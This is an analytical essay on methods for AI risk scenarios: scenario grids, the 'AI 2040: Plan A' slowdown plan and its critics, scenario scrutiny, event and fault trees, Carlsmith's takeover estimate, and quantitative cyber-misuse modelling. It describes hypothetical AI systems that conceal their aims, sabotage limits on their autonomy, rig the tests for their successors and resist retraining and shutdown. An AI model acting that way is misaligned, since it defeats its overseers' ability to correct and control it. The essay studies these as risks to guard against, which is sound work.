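| Government Office for Science, first edition | 5, with two values each | 32 | Checks on pairs, then an expert vote | 5 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9, yes or no | 512 | Checks on pairs and trios, then grouping by judgment | 5, with two endings each |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14, with three or four values each | 15,116,544 | Averaged survey ratings, then clustering by algorithm | 4 |

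### How the axes shape the findings

A set of futures can seem to support a conclusion that its makers built into it. The first British edition reports as a consistent theme that problems are harder to manage when countries don't act together. But none of its five scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation, so there was no cooperative future to compare them with. The conclusion may well be true, but the set could not have shown otherwise. Augmented Growth, which scores 5, provides the missing cooperative future.

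The 2026 revision created a similar problem elsewhere. Take-Off is now the only scenario with the highest capability, and it also has the lowest scores for safety and cooperation, so a reader cannot tell which of the three makes it so dangerous. Its earlier version had a safety score of 4, so readers could compare a future with very capable and fairly safe AI to the unsafe one in Unpredictable Advanced AI. The new set allows that comparison only at lower levels of capability, as between Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

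Choosing futures for their relevance can bias a set in the same way. The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It wanted to limit the number of futures and thought those with misuse were more useful to policymakers, though it did not consider the omitted worlds unlikely. A ban on releasing such models will look better across the set than it should, because the set is missing the futures in which the ban would do the most harm.

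The Centre for Future Generations' press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* says that significant transformation lies ahead in all five scenarios the Centre examined. But five scenarios chosen partly to provoke thought cannot establish that a less dramatic future is impossible. The Centre's *AI preparedness* makes better use of them by identifying twenty policy options that perform well in all five. That is a demanding test, but passing it shows only that a policy is robust across the scenarios the Centre chose.

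The scenarios' creators mostly concede that their choices shape the results. The Centre says that judgments of plausibility and relevance vary from person to person, and that it recruited outside experts to find its blind spots. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not exhaustive and encourages departments to adapt them. The health department adapted them by keeping only the three that assume high capability and redefining the other axes for hospitals and care homes. These are good answers for people using the futures to test a plan, but they don't justify treating a feature shared by all five as a discovery about the world.

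### When five futures look equally likely

Readers who see five futures side by side, with similar headings and lengths, may assume that each has about a one in five chance. In the first edition of the British scenarios, two of the five had the top score for capability and one had the lowest. In the second, one had the top score and two had the lowest. A reader who counted scenarios would conclude that the office had come to expect less from AI, even though that edition opens by describing how dramatically AI had advanced. The counts changed because the team merged two similar scenarios and rescored a third.

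The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it instead of asking which was most probable. That is reasonable in a workshop, but it helps less when a department has to divide a budget between retraining displaced workers and preparing for an AI system that resists control. If nobody supplies odds, the officials will use their own, probably without writing them down. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that a strategy would ideally work in every scenario but that most will work only in some, so someone has to decide which scenarios are more likely. It recommends using scenarios to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

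### Risks beyond the grid

Each axis extends only as far as its makers find plausible by a certain date, so the grid leaves out anything more extreme. The first British edition treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030. The second edition includes part of that danger in its Take-Off scenario, where the leading AI system conceals its aims, sabotages work that might limit its autonomy and controls critical systems. But the scenario ends in 2030, before the system has caused the worst harm, and the possibility of an existential threat appears only in a short outlook to 2040.

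The office addresses this gap with a separate exercise in which a department tests its plans against shocks, such as policies that fail, trends that stop, or events that nobody expected. In one example, safety checks agreed between governments and AI companies don't work because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses. The exercise covers the gap in principle, but the shocks lack the pages of detail that each scenario has, and a department short of time can easily skip the exercise.

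Somebody writing about an extreme risk can instead assume that risk in every scenario. *AI Clarity*, a research programme at Convergence Analysis, concentrates on futures in which AI capable of transforming society arrives within a decade, because society would have little time to adapt. The invented company could do the same by assuming that its models have unintended aims and varying only whether the models conceal those aims and how close the rival is. That gives four dangerous futures, and the company could see whether its retraining team helps in each. It would not learn whether the team is worth paying for if the models have no unintended aims.

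## Writing a scenario of what should happen

A normative scenario describes how to reach a chosen goal. It gives officials a course of action, which they may still lack after reading several scenarios about dangerous futures. It also illustrates risk indirectly, because the writer has to include everything needed to reach the goal safely, and readers can see how much that is.

The most detailed example about AI is *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

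### From 2027 to 2040

According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), six people led by Thomas Larsen wrote the 90-page text for US policymakers. Scott Alexander, who contributed some passages, explains its central rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good decisions, by stipulation, while all other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that serves them.

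The story goes as follows:

- **2027–2028:** Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and AI dominates the presidential election.
- **2029:** The president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Companies declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and all new training runs stop.
- **2030–2035:** Training resumes under shared limits. Nearly all AI research is public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and AI gradually reaches the level of the best human experts.
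- **2035–2040:** Capabilities stay at that level while people and AI systems work on alignment.
- **2040:** Regulators loosen the limits. People hand over so many institutions that they could no longer shut the AI systems down, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Agreements between rivals tend to break down; the nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. About 1.5 percent of existing chips might stay hidden, and the team calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a few scattered computers would be enough to build something dangerous.

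Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the team's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the agreement would have only about a 4 percent chance of lasting fifty years.

### The other plans, and what happens if this one fails

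The story forks in 2029, and shorter branches follow what happens if America chooses differently. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, had already used similar letters for a range of plans. The table combines estimates that Hamamoto collected from the project's supplements. The two middle columns give Eli Lifland's estimates, which assume that America attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

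| Plan | What America does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Buys time with regulation at home | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
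| D | Races, with as little as 1% of resources going to safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His colleagues don't all share his numbers. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7 percent for an earlier version of Plan A with about ten years of international cooperation. Lifland's figure implies a risk of 28 percent.

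Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, is not in the table because Lifland gave no figures for it. The team is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but expects a shutdown agreement to collapse into another race, with less safety research done in the meantime.

The supplements also compare the effort involved. Plan D devotes 500,000 Nvidia H100 chip-years of computing to safety, and Plan A devotes 100 billion, 200,000 times as much. Plan A also needs foreign inspectors in American data centres, a five-year stop at the most profitable moment in the industry's history, and an unusually wise president. Even then, Lifland puts the chance of takeover above one in four. Showing that so much risk remains after so much effort probably conveys his view of the danger more forcefully than another story about extinction would.

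However, proposing a plan with serious downsides shows only that the writer believes the danger is real, and isn't evidence that it is. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi, who takes the danger very seriously, says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan because it has real downsides.

The low odds in the last column matter less than they would in a forecast. By Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the chance of takeover by 0.10 × (72 − 25), or 4.7 percentage points. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how hard it is to move the ten points, which the table doesn't show.

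The side branches contain less detail than the main story and end without a definite outcome, as one of the writers explained in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. Plans C and D only refer readers to the two endings of *AI 2027*. This makes the comparison uneven, though it doesn't clearly favour Plan A, since more detail also gives critics more to attack.

Plan A could also fail after America has adopted it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the agreement broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. How much this matters depends on how high the risk would be without the plan. If a race would cause extinction 99 percent of the time anyway, a faster one can't make things much worse. If the risk is only 10 percent, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented any sudden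 leap, the plan could cause the leap it was meant to prevent.

The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so each side can seize or destroy the other's machines if the agreement collapses. Friedman replies that such exposed machines could tempt a government to strike first, or to rush into using them before it loses them. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side's weapons can survive an attack, whereas these data centres are deliberately placed where they can't.

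### Testing a policy by writing its success

The AI Futures Project wrote its recommendation as a story partly to test it, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. According to *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, many AI policies fail this test when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. After each event, the writer asks "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing.

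Suppose a new law requires the invented company to keep its human retraining team. The company hires ten people, but this is not yet an equilibrium, because the team is expensive and the law doesn't specify what it must do all day. By summer the managers have lent eight of the ten to a product launch. The writer therefore adds a yearly test in which the team has to retrain a model while an inspector watches. The writer must then ask who pays the inspector, and what the inspector gains by failing a company that employs half the town.

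The AI Futures Project lists six kinds of weakness that this can expose:

| Weakness | Example of a proposal | What comes out in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights, or appeals to values nobody opposes | Develop AGI democratically, with many nations | The proposer may have no idea who would do what |
| Bad analogies | Retrain displaced workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AGI can also do the jobs they would move to |
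| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | China starts a crash programme that needs a year, and America has no plan for that year |
| Optimistic assumptions and ignored incentives | Sign an international safety agreement | Countries that would otherwise be racing look for ways out |
| Inconsistencies | Pause jointly with China before AI outperforms human programmers | Much of the technology for checking compliance doesn't exist yet |
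| Missing what is important | Make AI companies liable for harm | A company two months ahead of a Chinese rival still can't afford to switch off a model it distrusts |

The inconsistency in the fifth row comes from the team's own draft of Plan A. The writers wanted America and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman programmer, but then realised that neither government could rely on such an agreement without a way to verify it. So they added a crash programme for verification technology earlier in the story, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. The change also affected what they recommend today, because the technology must be funded well before the agreement to be ready in time.

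This is the best evidence for the method, since it led the writers to a specific, checkable priority they say they had missed. But adding the programme to the story doesn't mean it will succeed. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track, although the story goes from immature prototypes to tracking nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years.

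The liability example is less convincing as a refutation. A supporter of liability may be worried about criminals misusing AI, and in that future courts still exist to make companies pay. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and says the method is valuable partly because it leads people to argue about which future is more plausible. It also accepts that a modest policy need not save the world by itself. For such a policy, it suggests finding a story in which the policy does make a difference, then asking how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events.

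A grand plan needs a plausible success story, but having one isn't enough to show that the plan is good. The project compares the story to a blueprint in a bid for a construction contract. A client shouldn't hire a builder just for submitting a blueprint, but can reasonably turn away a builder who can't produce one.

The project concedes four costs:

- Readers can't tell which details are important or how confident the writer is. Nobody writes "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".
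- A busy official can read a list of principles at a glance but not a scenario. The team added a one-page summary of Plan A two months after publication.
- Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped over.
- Writers can become attached to a single future, since people tend to judge events more likely once they can easily picture them.

A reader commenting on the project's post also pointed out that governments don't always follow their interests, citing American tariffs and export controls that seemed to come from ego or whim. The project's position is that a story may depart from equilibrium as long as the writer gives the reason. The largest departure in Plan A is that America shows good judgement, and the only reason for it is that the writers wanted it to.

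### The politics of Plan A

Friedman mainly objects that a test of a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. America and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still find no bargain that both would accept. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions America would find hardest to make. If the agreement instead preserved a large American lead, China would see it as containment.

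He also thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths. In it, the American government suddenly directs private industry as China's can, although the courts, Congress and the states all have a say. China accepts the kind of independent audit its ruling party has always resisted.

The team's fullest answer is in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, had complained that, according to the plan, China will agree because the plan fixes everything. The team replies that the present situation is terrible for China, and that Chinese leaders will realise this as AI improves and America stays ahead. That is a decent reason for China to want some agreement, but it doesn't explain why America would give up its lead. The story therefore assumes America's agreement and tests only China's.

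thezvi offers a different defence, that politics looks impossible until a crisis makes it possible. In January 2020 almost nobody expected long lockdowns or trillions of dollars in government payments. This is a good reason to have a plan ready before the crisis. But a crisis can also make other drastic policies possible. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the scenario never considers one of them, in which the US government simply takes over the AI companies. Plan B comes close, since by Hamamoto's account it merges the workforce, chips and algorithms of the major American companies into one project that the president ultimately controls.

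Krier also worries that the plan gives the state tools for political repression, such as devices that monitor data centres and the power to shut down most training. The team answers that the government can already look inside data centres and block exports of a model, and that the plan would let the public see what officials see. One reader objected that a president who used those powers today would lose a lot of political support and might be blocked in court. Under Plan A their use would be routine, so the comparison with existing powers understates the change.

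The team has conceded some points. It told Krier that it doesn't love its own proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion. Hamamoto reports that in August, a month after publication, the team wrote that it might be better in practice to start with regulation at home and extend it to other countries later. This reverses the order in the story and is closer to Friedman's advice to begin with narrow obligations and laws that can survive a change of government.

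### Whether a descriptive scenario can leave values out

Plan A confuses readers partly because it mixes forecast with advice. According to thezvi, Richard Ngo, who helped criticise the drafts, called it an optimistic forecast and complained that readers can't tell which events the writers want and which they included for realism. In the last chapter, for example, the AI systems begin their final leap soon after the handover in 2040. Alexander says this timing is only for "narrative flow", and that if the systems asked to wait until 2100, people should let them. The team says it wishes it had separated forecast from advice better, but considers the problem inherent in the format.

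A purely descriptive scenario such as *AI 2027* avoids some, though not all, of these problems. Whether a company can train a certain model by a certain month does not depend on anyone's values, and people who want opposite futures can check the same figure.

By 2040, at the end of Plan A, people can no longer shut down the AI systems that run their institutions. The European Union's definition of loss of control includes losing the ability to shut a model down, so the team's success story arguably ends in loss of control, just as its disaster story does. The team considers Plan A a success because the systems have good values and people handed over power deliberately. Most readers would probably agree, but that is a value judgement, and someone who puts human self-rule above everything else could call both endings catastrophic.

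Lifland's estimates contain a similar judgement. He gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding takeover and a 42 percent chance of a great future. If a great future requires avoiding takeover, the remaining 30 percentage points are futures in which humans keep power but which he doesn't consider great. Someone who agreed with him about the probability of every event could still give a very different chance of a great future.

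Choosing which future to write about also involves values. Krier argues that it is easy to write a scenario that subtly favours a particular outcome, and that mixing description, prediction and advice in one detailed story makes it seem more coherent than it is. He makes the same complaint about *AI 2027*, citing another critic, Fleetingbits, on its mistaken predictions and theories of government. He adds that the community around such work judges its political track record selectively.

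Kokotajlo answers that *AI 2027* was a forecast and that its main branch had no intended ending. In its reply to Krier, his team also disputes that favouring an outcome is easy. The team says that while writing Plan A, it often had ideas it liked but then found that they contradicted another part of the story, so it had to choose between them. Detail clearly restricts a writer, but Plan A is itself a long and fairly coherent scenario that favours a particular outcome, so the restriction can't be very tight for a team with a year to work on it.

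Another complaint about *AI 2027*, which thezvi considers a strong one, is that it didn't tell anyone what to do. That gives Kokotajlo a better defence against the charge of advocacy. Even the hopeful ending was meant to show that survival was possible, not to propose a strategy. If the story was advocacy, it was advocacy for worrying about AI rather than for any particular law.

The date is a clearer case of selection. According to Hamamoto, when the writing began, Kokotajlo thought there were roughly even odds of events moving at least as fast as a 2027 date implied. By the time the team finished, his median estimate for AGI was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. A story set in 2033 would have represented most of the team at least as well and alarmed fewer people. The earlier date wasn't dishonest, but someone had to decide which member's expectations the public would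 read first. The team later set Plan A's default in 2030 to cover more of its uncertainty.

A forecast about people can also change what they do. Ngo objected to Plan A's picture of a race with China because he expects other disruptions to matter more. Larsen replied, according to thezvi, that people already think and talk this way, especially in Washington. That may be accurate, but an official who reads that China is bound to race has another reason to race first.

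The author of the invented case can write a version in which an engineer catches the problem in July or one in which nobody does. Both could happen. A board that reads only the second will probably slow the handover to the models, and an author who hopes for that result should tell the board about the first version too.

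## Turning a story into a causal chain with probabilities

A board that reads a story about losing control of its models will want to know how likely that is, but the story follows only one sequence of events and leaves out how often each event would have turned out differently. Risk analysts therefore rewrite the story as a causal chain, an ordered series of steps from a first hazard to a final harm. They then estimate the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

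Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that risk modeling needs both scenarios and numerical estimates. People who estimate without scenarios tend to measure whatever is easy to measure, such as test scores, and nobody can tell from scenarios alone which danger deserves the money. The paper uses Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk, which covers what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be.

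### The parts of a risk scenario

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and it may exist for years without hurting anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each of six risks by a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. Because people want capable AI, little can be done about this hazard itself, so most remedies have to come later in the chain.

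Three entries are enough to compare risks, but an estimate also needs preconditions, intermediate events and barriers (anything meant to stop the chain).

| Part | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Capable research models with aims the company did not intend |
| Preconditions | A rival close enough to make delay costly; models that are able to evade oversight and inclined to do so |
| Intermediate events | The models take over the tests for their successors and favour those that share their aims |
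| Barriers | Spot checks, the old human-written tests, retraining, going back to an earlier model, switching off |
| Harm | Thousands of firms depend on models that serve the wrong aims, and nobody can correct them |

The second precondition has two parts. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a system must be able to escape control and also have a tendency to use its abilities that way.

Barriers are the easiest part to leave out. They have all failed by the end of a disaster story, and an author doesn't have to explain the failure of a barrier they never thought of.

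### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts use two kinds of diagram to organise these parts. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

An event tree starts from an initiating event and runs forward, splitting wherever something can go right or wrong. Suppose the invented company has just handed most of its research to its models, and that each of the next five steps has a 0.8 chance of going wrong if all the earlier ones did. (These figures, like the others for this company, are invented.)

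| Step | Chance that the story ends safely here |
|---|---|
| 1. The models have unintended aims | 20% |
| 2. The company lets them write the tests for their successors | 16% |
| 3. The checks miss the biased selection | 12.8% |
| 4. Retraining and going back to an older model both fail | 10.2% |
| 5. The company cannot switch the models off | 8.2% |
| **All five go wrong** | **32.8%** |

The safe endings add up to 67 percent. A writer who only tells the disaster has left out two thirds of the tree.

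To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the harm and works backward, identifying at each stage what would be enough to cause it. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur. For example, the company loses control only if retraining, going back and switching off all fail. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough. Retraining fails if nobody can read the software, or if the people who could read it have moved to other work.

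If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each cause does *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1. If there is a 0.5 chance that the software is unreadable and a 0.4 chance that the team has moved, retraining fails with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.7.

Drawing the tree can also show that one cause sits under several gates. If the models have rewritten so much of the company's software that nobody understands it, retraining them may fail, and so may switching them off, because nobody knows what else would stop working. An analyst who treated retraining and switching off as independent safeguards would think the company is safer than it is.

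### Five steps and three routes

If each of five steps has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. Someone who agreed that every step was likely may be surprised that the whole chain probably won't happen.

But the same harm could also occur if an intruder tampered with the training, or if the staff handed over so many decisions that they could no longer follow what the models do. If the three routes are independent and each has a probability of 0.33, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or about 0.70. A board that heard only one of these stories would get a very different impression of the risk than if it heard all three.

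Real routes are seldom independent. Suppose all three begin the same way, with a rival so close that the managers start cutting corners. If that doesn't happen, none of the routes can. The table shows the effect of sharing the opening steps, with the probability of every step still at 0.8.

| Opening steps in common | Chance that at least one route occurs |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One | 64% |
| Two | 57% |
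| Three | 49% |
| Four | 41% |
| All five | 33% |

The three routes in the last row are really the same route described three times. Published stories of AI takeover often have a lot in common, so ten stories aren't necessarily ten separate reasons to worry.

Within a single chain, a shared cause has the opposite effect. Suppose the company is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a careless company each step has a 95 percent chance of going wrong, and in a careful one 65 percent. The average is 80 percent, so an analyst who considers the steps one at a time will multiply five 0.8s together and get 33 percent again. The right answer is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.65⁵, which is 44 percent. A company that has already failed four times is probably careless, so its chance of failing a fifth time is about 90 percent. The analyst used the chance of each step on its own instead of its chance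 given the earlier failures.

### Do stages make a disaster look too likely or too unlikely?

Irrelevant details make an exact story less probable without making the harm it describes less probable. If we add five details to the invented case, each with even odds, such as whether the engineer makes her discovery before or after lunch, the probability of that exact story drops from 33 percent to 1 percent. The probability of the harm is still 33 percent, because the company also loses control in the versions where those details differ. The multiplication should include only details whose removal would change the conclusion. Some critics say that detailed stories of AI catastrophe must be improbable because they multiply so many claims together. Their objection holds for the exact story, and for readers who take the detail itself as a reason for belief, as people in experiments on vivid stories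 tend to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has the opposite complaint. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy: by splitting an outcome into enough stages, an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely. His standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At about 50 percent each, they gave him a 2 percent chance. Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove that the estimate was bad, since 2 percent events do happen, but Yudkowsky identifies three errors that would make such estimates too low:

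- The analyst doesn't really suppose that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start.
- People are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, so every extra stage lowers the total.
- The outcome may have routes that skip some of the stages.

The careless company illustrates the first error, and the three routes illustrate the third. The second occurs if an analyst splits each of the company's five steps in two and gives each half a probability of 0.8 because that feels like the right number for "likely". The total then falls from 33 percent to 11 percent, although nothing about the company has changed. To keep the total the same, each half would need a probability of about 0.89.

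The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In 2021, he divided the argument for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| | Premise, in short | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% |
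| 2 | They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3 | Versions that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| 4 | Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do very great damage | 65% |
| 5 | This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith avoids part of Yudkowsky's criticism because his probabilities are conditional and his premises, such as the fourth, are broad enough to cover many different stories. However, the result is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 2 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The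 list leaves out catastrophes that don't involve machines seeking power, so it can't give the total risk from AI.

Multiplying stages can also exaggerate a danger. Suppose someone says that the company stays in control only if five safeguards all work, and gives each an 80 percent chance. Multiplying these gives a 33 percent chance of staying in control and a 67 percent chance of losing it. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about whether disaster requires several failures or safety requires several successes. An analyst can check for bias by estimating the chain to disaster and the chain to safety separately. If the two probabilities don't add up to roughly 100 percent, at least one of them is wrong.

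Both complaints are about misuse of the same arithmetic, and neither is a reason to give it up. An author can address the first by counting only the details that matter, and the second by estimating the probability of each step given the earlier ones and considering other routes to the same outcome.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also describes problems with splitting. An expert asked whether a hostile state would break into a network draws on knowledge of many possible ways in, but a model that divides the question into steps includes only the ways its makers thought of. Different experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each step, and then their combined numbers don't describe a coherent story. Murray, Barrett and colleagues still split the chance of success quite finely, because a finer model shows which step to defend,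 and they stop when splitting would introduce more error than it removes.

### A method tested on cyberattacks

The method in that paper multiplies three quantities: how often somebody starts the chain, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse, the first quantity is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes in a year.

An invented example shows why it helps to estimate the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per success separately. Fifty criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $3 million. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.02 × $3 million, or $12 million a year. If AI adds ten groups and raises attempts per group to six, the success rate to 3 percent and the damage per success to $4 million, the expected damage rises to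 $43.2 million a year. None of these changes is dramatic, but together they multiply the expected damage by 3.6.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The taxonomies in the paper allow 560 combinations, so the modellers discard implausible ones and keep those that are common or where AI is likely to help most.
2. Divide each scenario into the quantities above, with a chain of steps for the attack.
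3. Estimate every quantity without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, which at present mostly means benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times over, which gives a spread of possible damage instead of one figure.

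In the fifth step, experts make their estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them. Because this can take up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, the team also used a language model, prompted with the profiles of five security specialists, to produce estimates with less work.

The team also tested whether its human reviewers were paying attention. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to an expert for review. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and his field has plenty of past cases to compare the probabilities against.

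Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven, the estimated damage was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. In some scenarios AI mostly added attempts, and in others it mostly made them more successful. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios, and the language model often predicted a smaller effect than they did, particularly for numbers of attackers and amounts of damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts can find out which number they disagree about, which they can't do when one says the risk is "significant" and another says it isn't.

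The method would be harder to use on the invented company. It is meant to cover loss of control eventually, but there are no past cases, and no version of the event without AI, to use in the third step. Laboratory experiments can't simply fill the gap. Uuk and colleagues rate strategic deception by models "weakly plausible", the same as loss of control as a whole, and that rating doesn't give an analyst a number to use. They add that a risk with a complicated causal structure can look less well supported than a simple one that is no more dangerous. They advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for both.

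### Asking underwriters about things that have never happened

Insurers already estimate losses from invented disasters. The American government's terrorism insurance programme sends them a scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind from the southwest. The insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

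*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this routinely for advanced AI. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters gives each story a probability and a distribution of losses. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process starts again with new stories. The simplest version of the calculation multiplies an event's rate by its average loss. For example, an event expected once in 200 years that costs $40 billion (invented figures) has an expected cost of $200 million a year.

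Analysts can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of, and people tend to imagine future disasters as repeats of past ones. The proposal aims to address this problem. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round of storytelling moves some from the third group to the second.

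They also want the two groups to stay independent, which is a good idea. A writer who has spent a month on a story is the wrong person to judge how likely it is. An underwriter can raise alarm, but can also reduce it by giving a frightening story a very low probability.

The Atlanta example supports only half of the proposal, though. Insurers are asked what they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely the bomb is, and they can answer by looking up which buildings they cover. An underwriter given the story of the invented company could reasonably estimate what its customers would lose if the models failed them. But the underwriter would have to ask the same few AI researchers as everybody else how likely the models are to have unintended aims.

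### How far to trust the result

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on what is still missing from this kind of work. One weakness is that most current models assume their quantities are independent and seldom justify it. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, so the steps of an attack tend to succeed together, just as the careless company's failures tend to occur together. But modellers have to guess another number for each relationship they add. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45. The participants doubted that more detail helps when there is so little data, and worried that it gives a false sense of accuracy.

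Another problem is that the modellers can work out only a few scenarios, so their total may be only a lower bound on the risk. For simplicity, Murray, Barrett and colleagues set the standard correction for unmodelled routes to zero. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but a regulator needs an upper bound to certify a system as safe.

Nobody can check the overall estimates against real events either, because the purpose of modelling an AI catastrophe is to prevent it. The workshop's partial solution is to test individual links in the chain. For example, an experiment can measure how much an AI model helps novices with one stage of an attack, and the modellers can compare the result with their estimate for that stage.

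The participants also expected the field to need several models of the same risk instead of one. Two models may give different estimates of a danger and still show that the same remedy helps most, which is enough for many decisions. Suppose a well-funded retraining team at the invented company would halve the chance that step 4 goes wrong. That halves the probability of the whole chain, whatever the other four numbers are, so an analyst who starts from 10 percent and one who starts from 50 can agree about the effect. But they have to agree about the routes to losing control before they can agree about the remedy. If there are two other independent routes that the team does nothing about, the chance of losing control falls only from 70 percent to 62, whereas a remedy that halved one step on all three routes would bring it down to 42.

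### What the law requires

In Europe, writing such scenarios is now part of how AI companies show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can sign for this purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter applies to the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, it commits companies to identify a model's systemic risks, develop scenarios for each one, then model and estimate each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Loss of control is one of four risks the code names. The code describes modelling as specifying the "pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which is close to the causal chain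 described here. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must carry out a full assessment at least before putting the model on the market, and must report to the EU's AI Office.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without saying what they are, and experts haven't agreed on which methods qualify. A company could therefore submit a few paragraphs of narrative or a simulation with hundreds of quantities, and it isn't obvious which would fall short of the standard.

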